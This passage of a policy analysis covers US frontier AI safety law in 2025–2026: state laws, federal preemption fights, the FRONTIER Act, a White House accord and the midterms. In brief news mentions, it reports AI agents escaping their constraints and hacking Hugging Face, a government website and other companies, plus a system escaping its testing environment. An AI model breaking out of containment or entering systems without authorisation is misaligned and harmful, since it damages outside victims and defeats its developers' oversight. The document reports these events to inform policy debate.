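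The Illinois audit requirement is the most important addition. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and may see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from requiring companies to describe their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

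The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, but the act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. California returned to the subject in September 2026 with laws on AI auditing.

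### Why some developers changed sides

Anthropic had given SB 1047 qualified support, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it supported New York's law when Hochul signed it, while still asking for federal legislation. The companies may have changed their positions because the laws had become easy to accept, or because their own aims had changed.

The comparison with SB 1047 strongly supports the first explanation. Under SB 53, a developer no longer risked having a release blocked or paying a fine tied to the cost of its model. In its letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the earlier bill. Anthropic was endorsing the narrowed bill, since its letter mentions the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that lawmakers had added in the late amendments.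 It might not have endorsed the version of SB 53 with audits and $10 million fines.

A weak law gives a company less reason to oppose it, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic actively supported SB 53. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic and several rivals already published safety frameworks and detailed reports on their models, so a law requiring this would require little extra work from Anthropic and would prevent less careful companies from gaining an advantage.

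Since the fight over SB 1047, several large AI companies had also agreed to do much of what SB 53 required. By September 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had signed the EU code, which is stricter than SB 53 on testing, outside evaluation and incident reports. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, and said it wanted more consistent reporting from all of them.

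Much of the wider industry still opposed SB 53 after the cuts, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. CalChamber and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the revenue threshold would exclude small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. The expert group had given the same warning, but removing the revenue threshold would not by itself have brought DeepSeek's R1 model under the bill.

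The two explanations are hard to separate in California because SB 53 was easy to comply with, partly because it required what leading developers already did. Illinois's SB 315 is a somewhat better test because it restored an audit requirement that both California bills had once contained. The Illinois House approved it unanimously, according to Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. The vote suggests that resistance to outside checks had weakened, though it is only indirect evidence of what companies wanted.

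State laws have become stricter since SB 53. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports and raised the fine for repeated violations. Illinois added an audit requirement that California had considered and dropped, and set it to start two years earlier. Passing a modest law first may have made the later ones easier to pass, because legislators had a tested text to work from and companies had procedures they could extend. But none of the three laws includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

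### Evidence of compliance

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but California has not yet had to publish any figures on how it is working. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how often something went wrong without identifying the companies involved. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

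Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and a report for each new model, but they cannot easily tell whether its staff follow the framework. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the most likely source of that information is employees who work on these risks. Only the Attorney General can sue if staff do not follow the framework.

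## Attempts to override state AI laws

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws on frontier models, either by passing a valid law that conflicts with them or by forbidding states to legislate on the subject. Since May 2025, President Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried to use this power, or lesser measures, against state AI laws. By early December 2026, they had passed no statute and won no court ruling, although Colorado had replaced its main AI law under pressure.

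### Two attempts in Congress in 2025

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, but Senate rules require everything in such a bill to affect spending or revenue. Senators therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws by giving up some of that money.

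Technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium. State officials from both parties opposed it, and so did Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who was "instrumental" in defeating it, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The opposition was less firm than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate version, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. But the moratorium was easy to attack because it would have suspended state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

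In late 2025 supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### Order 14365 and what followed from it

A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can direct the executive branch's lawsuits and spending. Trump used both powers in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. He ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers can argue that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but a judge must agree before the law is blocked.

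Trump also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The condition applies to the part of a $42.5 billion programme that states do not need for building networks. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The funding condition could face a similar objection, because courts generally expect Congress to authorise conditions on federal grants. States that need the money may still choose not to challenge the condition in court.

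The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. The proposal was for a "minimally burdensome national standard" under which states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws, including those against fraud and those that protect children and consumers. They would also keep control over where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026).

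The line between development and use is hard to draw. Texas, a Republican state, prohibits the development of AI that encourages people to harm themselves, which is also the kind of protection the White House said it wanted to preserve. A law professor told the Associated Press that a statute based on the framework could override parts of the Texas law and leave others in force.

House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once, but a bill would also have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, complained that the framework lacked "strong accountability for AI companies". Blackburn, who had done much to stop the moratorium, was friendlier than she had been in 2025. Two days before the White House published its framework, she had introduced a draft bill that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, the state laws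 that matter most to people worried about catastrophe. Many defenders of state authority care chiefly about children, consumers and artists, and a deal that protected those groups could divide these defenders from AI safety advocates.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a federal law can override a state law without mentioning it, if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

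This theory requires a real conflict, and the FTC's founding statute does not mention AI. A policy statement also does not bind the courts. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and companies could still cite a final statement when they sued a state. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### Colorado's retreat before a ruling

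Colorado's 2024 act required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the act in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

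Federal pressure only partly explains why Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act. Four months before Trump signed Executive Order 14365, legislators had already delayed the act, and the governor had disliked parts of it from the beginning. The lawsuits probably made it more attractive to settle this existing dispute within the state. Colorado had already replaced the 2024 version by the time the FTC used the state's law as an example of one that federal law might override.

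Utah's frontier bill died after the White House wrote to a Republican leader in the state Senate. But Illinois enacted its frontier law, the strictest so far, seven months after the order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade group had asked for a veto. These few cases suggest that federal pressure works best on states whose leaders belong to the president's party or already doubt the law in question. Colorado changed its law before the court reached a judgment, so neither the Justice Department nor the states that held out have a precedent to rely on.

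### The FRONTIER Act

Supporters of preemption made a more serious offer in June 2026, when two House members proposed federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsored the bill to put the AI testing centre into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits every six months. These duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

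Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Two software industry groups supported the draft. Trade unions and consumer groups objected to the preemption clause, and the Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought the draft offered too little in return for the powers states would lose.

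Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. On 23 July, they and two more members from each party introduced the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act. It sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Companies covered | Main duties |
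|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
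| Very large frontier developer | Those that also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

Several of these duties go beyond state law. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas California lets each company write its own. The outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether the largest companies' safeguards were adequate, which Illinois's auditors will not have to do.

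The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both are hard to measure, and a company that expected its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify taking a large risk.

The incident rules are also broader. California requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control over a frontier model. When Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, helped introduce the bill, she mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Fines would reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a single violation that lasted 30 days could cost:

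30 × $1 million = $30 million

The most far-reaching provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model. No state has enacted a comparable power. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

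In return, states would lose much of their authority over frontier developers. Section 9 would forbid them to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could leave existing laws in place, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause is otherwise narrower than the June draft. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The June draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law might survive under the July text because it concerns copyright and privacy more than catastrophe.

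### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9 would bar states from adding stricter duties in the three areas. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make it a minimum standard instead. State laws that protect people better than the federal act would stand, and the act would override weaker ones.

The difference is easiest to see in a single provision. SB 53 normally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. Each proposal would treat that deadline differently:

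| Proposal | Effect on California's 15-day deadline |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | California could not enforce it, and no federal deadline would replace it |
| Order 14365 | It stays in force unless a court strikes it down, but California could lose broadband money |
| White House framework | Congress would probably bar it as a rule on AI development |
| June 2026 draft | A federal deadline, also of 15 days, would replace it for three years |
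| FRONTIER Act, July text | A federal deadline of 72 hours would replace it, and California could not set a shorter one |
| November 2026 outline | A stricter federal deadline would replace it, but California could set a shorter one |

California's present deadline would therefore disappear under the July text and probably under the November outline too. The two differ in how freely the state could respond later. If an escaped model did serious damage in the 72 hours before its developer had to report the escape, California could then require reports within a day only if the federal rule was a minimum that states could exceed.

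A federal floor also creates a new legal problem, because someone must decide which law is more protective. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year but spends less than $1 billion on AI development over three years. SB 53 would require it to publish a safety framework, while the FRONTIER Act would not. The federal act is stricter on incident reports. A court could compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and the two methods might give different answers. Broadband Breakfast noted on 29 November that the full text of the new version was not yet public.

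The floor may also make the bill harder to pass. Companies had supported the bill as a way to avoid state laws, but they would gain little from it if they had to meet both the federal requirements and any stricter state ones. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him, according to reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could pass an AI package before the end of the year. If it doesn't, Trahan will be working with a Democratic majority in the House from January, but the bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

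### One national rule or fifty

The best reason for a single federal rule is that developers train a model once and offer it everywhere. A dangerous model built in Texas threatens people in Ohio as much as Texans. The federal government also has resources that states lack, including intelligence on foreign hackers, classified testing and the power to negotiate with other countries. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could stop a dangerous model anywhere in the country, and outside experts would examine the largest developers whether or not their home states cared about AI safety. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that time to get AI policy right was running out.

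The industry's own argument, which is about cost, is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions. Very few of the 131 laws concerned frontier developers, and the three states that regulate those developers already impose similar duties.

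Opponents of a ceiling can point out that states have enacted binding rules on frontier safety and Congress has not. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls preemption a "generational mistake" for this reason. Federal statutes are hard to repeal, which usually helps people who want safety rules to last. But a weak federal ceiling would be just as hard to strengthen, and states could not make up for it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute.

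A federal rule would also depend on the administration in office. The Commerce Department would license the outside bodies, write the minimum requirements and decide whether to stop a model. Administration officials have already told the department's own testing centre to stop publishing its results. State attorneys general could request incident reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a federal government that wanted to go easy on a company could sue it and settle for a small sum.

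On 22 November, the governors took a middle position in principles meant to guide the new Congress. A bipartisan council led by Wes Moore of Maryland, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah drew up the principles, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The federal government would handle national and international risks, and states would keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reported that the governors also warned against federal overreach and said they would judge any preemption proposal by their association's principles of federalism.

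The governors' division of labour would not necessarily protect the state frontier laws. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a clear example of a national risk, so Congress could override SB 53 and still claim to respect that division, as long as it left alone state laws on children, workers and consumers. Trahan's floor would leave the states more power over frontier developers than the governors' division requires.

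## How AI safety returned to the US agenda in 2026

In 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. By the end of 2026, President Trump had signed an AI safety accord with six technology companies, and Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, had won both chambers of Congress.

### Stronger models and rogue agents

Washington's interest in AI safety began to revive before anything went badly wrong. In May the government's testing centre signed agreements with three more developers. In June Trump signed his order on testing models for hacking ability, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), AI models were by then far more capable than in 2024, when most people knew them as tools for finding information and making images.

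In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents also attacked an Australian government website, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked other companies. According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), these incidents added to the pressure voters were already putting on lawmakers to curb or slow AI.

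The warnings of 2023 were mostly about future harms, but the incidents of 2026 had victims outside the AI developers. They also met Birkland's conditions for a disaster to open a policy window, because the developers acknowledged what their systems had done and organised groups already had bills to promote.

Former employees of AI companies also warned that the technology threatened humanity's existence. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it advances, and for global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, the only one of these steps it could take alone.

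Three days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs had appealed to Congress more directly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked it to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover the few companies with the most capable models and include independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted common standards for when developers should slow down or stop.

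Kingdon's policy windows can reopen, but Lehane feared that AI would outgrow the institutions meant to govern it. If that happened, waiting for the next window might be useless.

He also announced support for four California bills, including one on AI auditors and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. But the legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could influence only whether the governor signed them.

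Lawmakers also had reason to wonder how firmly OpenAI's leaders held this position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political spending network that wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. He and his wife gave $50 million in the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). In September he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

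### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump had dismissed talk of AI doom as "a hoax", and his officials distrusted outside evaluators. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that many of these evaluators had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. But five weeks before the election, Trump endorsed outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

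Each company that signed the accord on 29 September promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models did not hack other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

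The accord has no common testing method and no provision for a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four promises requires a company to publish the audit or send it to officials. The signatories were company heads or their deputies from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (by then part of SpaceX). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, the Hindustan Times reported.

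Some signatories were already doing part of this work. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks would require strong liability and regulation, and an end to the race between developers.

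The closest precedent for Trump's accord is Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump's accord could lose its force in the same way once he leaves office or loses interest.

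On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells his science adviser to propose a legal definition of the term "Super Intelligence". The order binds only federal agencies. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that it leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he has no background in technology. The Force coordinates AI policy across the government and reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

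The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter also calls for it to consider whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches and hacking. That could lead to a binding rule, but the Force can only recommend one. Clayton says his priority is for the United States to stay ahead, because "the risk of not being first is high". Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the Force, so a later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

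On 3 December the leaders of the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for a board committee to have reviewed compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to set the standards for the controls. They also promised to monitor their models in "critical areas", but had not fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The dates let outsiders see whether a company is late, but the accord is still "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

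### What voters were voting on

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23 per cent) or "major" (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress.

That figure is poor evidence of concern about AI safety, because the question asked about AI and data centres together. Someone worried about electricity bills could call the issue crucial without having heard of rogue AI agents. News reports also differ on what NBC asked. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* presents the figures as being about data centres alone, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* includes AI.

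Other surveys suggest that data centres account for much of the 56 per cent. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres being built in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

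Voters also want safer AI. A Quinnipiac University poll before the election found that 71 per cent preferred stricter AI guardrails and, in a separate question, that 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre nearby, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. But people can prefer stricter rules without changing their vote to get them. Democrats also had other advantages. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

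Congress can therefore respond to much of this anger without regulating frontier models. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has listed protecting consumers from higher energy costs among his priorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that includes protections for electricity customers. At the time, Trahan was still rewriting her bill on frontier safety.

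### What the money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation during the campaign. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, and Leading the Future had $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). They did not spend it all:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
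|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First, at 85 per cent to 59 per cent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a primary in that state. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator, who lost in one of the year's biggest upsets, NDTV Profit reported.

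Miller and colleagues found that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. The Democratic victory is therefore weak evidence about the effect of their money. Leading the Future may also have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, which would not show up in a count of victories. Public First did help two legislators who had written state AI laws win seats in the House, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

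### Bills for the new Congress

The new Congress will start with many more finished proposals than Congress had in 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys them. Besides the FRONTIER Act, the main ones on safety are:

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it |
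| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Homeland Security secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Mark Warner | Have NIST lead the testing and verification of models |
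| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Allow lawsuits against developers and operators over hacking by AI agents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer | Have NIST write security standards for organisations that use agents |

Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023, and his bill would revive a duty from SB 1047 that California, New York and Illinois all left out of their laws. The Sanders bill goes furthest, and its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI already reports that AI speeds up parts of its research, and AI agents have broken into secured systems, so whether existing models would count as superintelligence depends largely on how many of the criteria a model would have to meet.

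Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. To override his veto if every member voted, united Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate:

290 − 259 = 31

67 − 56 = 11

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks another crisis could produce such majorities. He told Reuters that Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year (*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, AsiaOne, 2026). The accord may help them, because the text Trump signed includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law. He would find it awkward to veto a bill that only turned the accord into law, though opponents could reply that the companies were already doing what it required.

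Democrats also disagree about who should write the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become House speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to draft legislation and respond quickly to incidents. But a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, so it will depend on the existing committees.

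Supporters of regulation also want different things. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI development, while Lehane wants rules that let it continue. Trahan and Obernolte disagree about how much power to leave to the states. If each group holds out for its own version, the next Congress could introduce many AI bills without enacting any of them.

Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their tools had acted in unintended ways. The Democrats were in the minority and could not require answers, but from January they can compel executives to testify and so obtain some of the incident information that no federal law yet requires companies to report.

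### How 2026 differs from 2023

| Condition | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Mostly warnings about future models | AI agents have broken into outside organisations' systems |
| Public salience | Widespread curiosity about ChatGPT, but no national election | 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor |
| Organised opposition | No dedicated network of political committees | Leading the Future, launched in 2025, spent at least $54 million |
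| Industry position | Altman asked for licensing; companies made voluntary commitments | OpenAI asked for mandatory rules; six companies signed a voluntary accord |
| Party control | Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | Republican president; Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 |

Industry's position changed less than it might appear from the table, since OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules in both years. The larger change is in who is willing to act. In 2023 the president was willing and Congress was divided, so advocates got an executive order. In 2027 many leaders in Congress will be willing, but the president probably won't be. A federal statute will be harder to get than Biden's order was, but much harder to undo.

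Advocates also have a better chance in the states than they did in 2023. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and legislators there can start from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trump cannot veto a state law, though Congress could override it.

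## How long regulation lasted in earlier technologies

Political scientists and economists have tried to measure how long executive orders, statutes and other policies last, but hardly any of the thousands of orders, programmes and votes in their averages concern a new technology. Four American cases, on genetic engineering, nuclear power, internet access and Congress's technology office, give a better idea of why governments reverse themselves and what remains when they do.

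### Measured survival

The main study of executive orders, Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), examined all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to test both features fixed when a president signs an order and later changes in the political climate. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she reports that orders written amid conflict between Congress and the president last longer because they tend to be of higher quality and have wider support.

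Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, found errors in these data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. The estimated effect of divided government could change from positive to negative depending on which other variables they included. Their most robust finding was that disagreement between presidents makes revocation more likely. They point out that President Reagan made about 23 per cent of the revocations in the original data with a single order in 1986, and that the White House called the revoked orders "obsolete or inactive".

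In their own analysis, which runs to January 2021, 74 per cent of the orders were never revoked. An order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and the risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

Biden's AI order did worse than these figures suggest. He signed it when Republicans controlled the House, which by Thrower's finding should have helped it last. One order cannot refute an average, but older data probably understate the risk to an order on a partisan subject today. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On his first day back in 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda.

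Orders last longer when their effects are hard for a successor to reverse. Lowande and Poznansky put orders that sell land, move property or reassign staff and assets in this group. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of them, against 30 per cent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled certain military equipment from police forces, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, and much of it was scrapped. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but police did not get the equipment back. The documents that Biden's AI order produced were much less of an obstacle to a successor.

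Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes, which usually have a statute and a budget behind them. They tracked all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and outright eliminations, especially when control of Congress changed parties. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited their estimate that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. If that risk is constant, the share that gets through the decade intact is between

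0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent.

These figures apply better to a government testing centre than to a duty on developers. When a spending programme stops, its recipients usually complain, whereas a reporting duty mainly affects companies that would like to be rid of it.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed a harder question, which is how much difference passing a policy makes decades later. He collected more than 800 state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Policies that barely passed and barely failed should be alike in most other ways, so the vote itself probably explains any later difference between them. After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had passed were in force, and so were just under 40 per cent of those that had failed, because supporters had won later. The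 effect of winning the vote was therefore about

80 − 40 = 40 percentage points.

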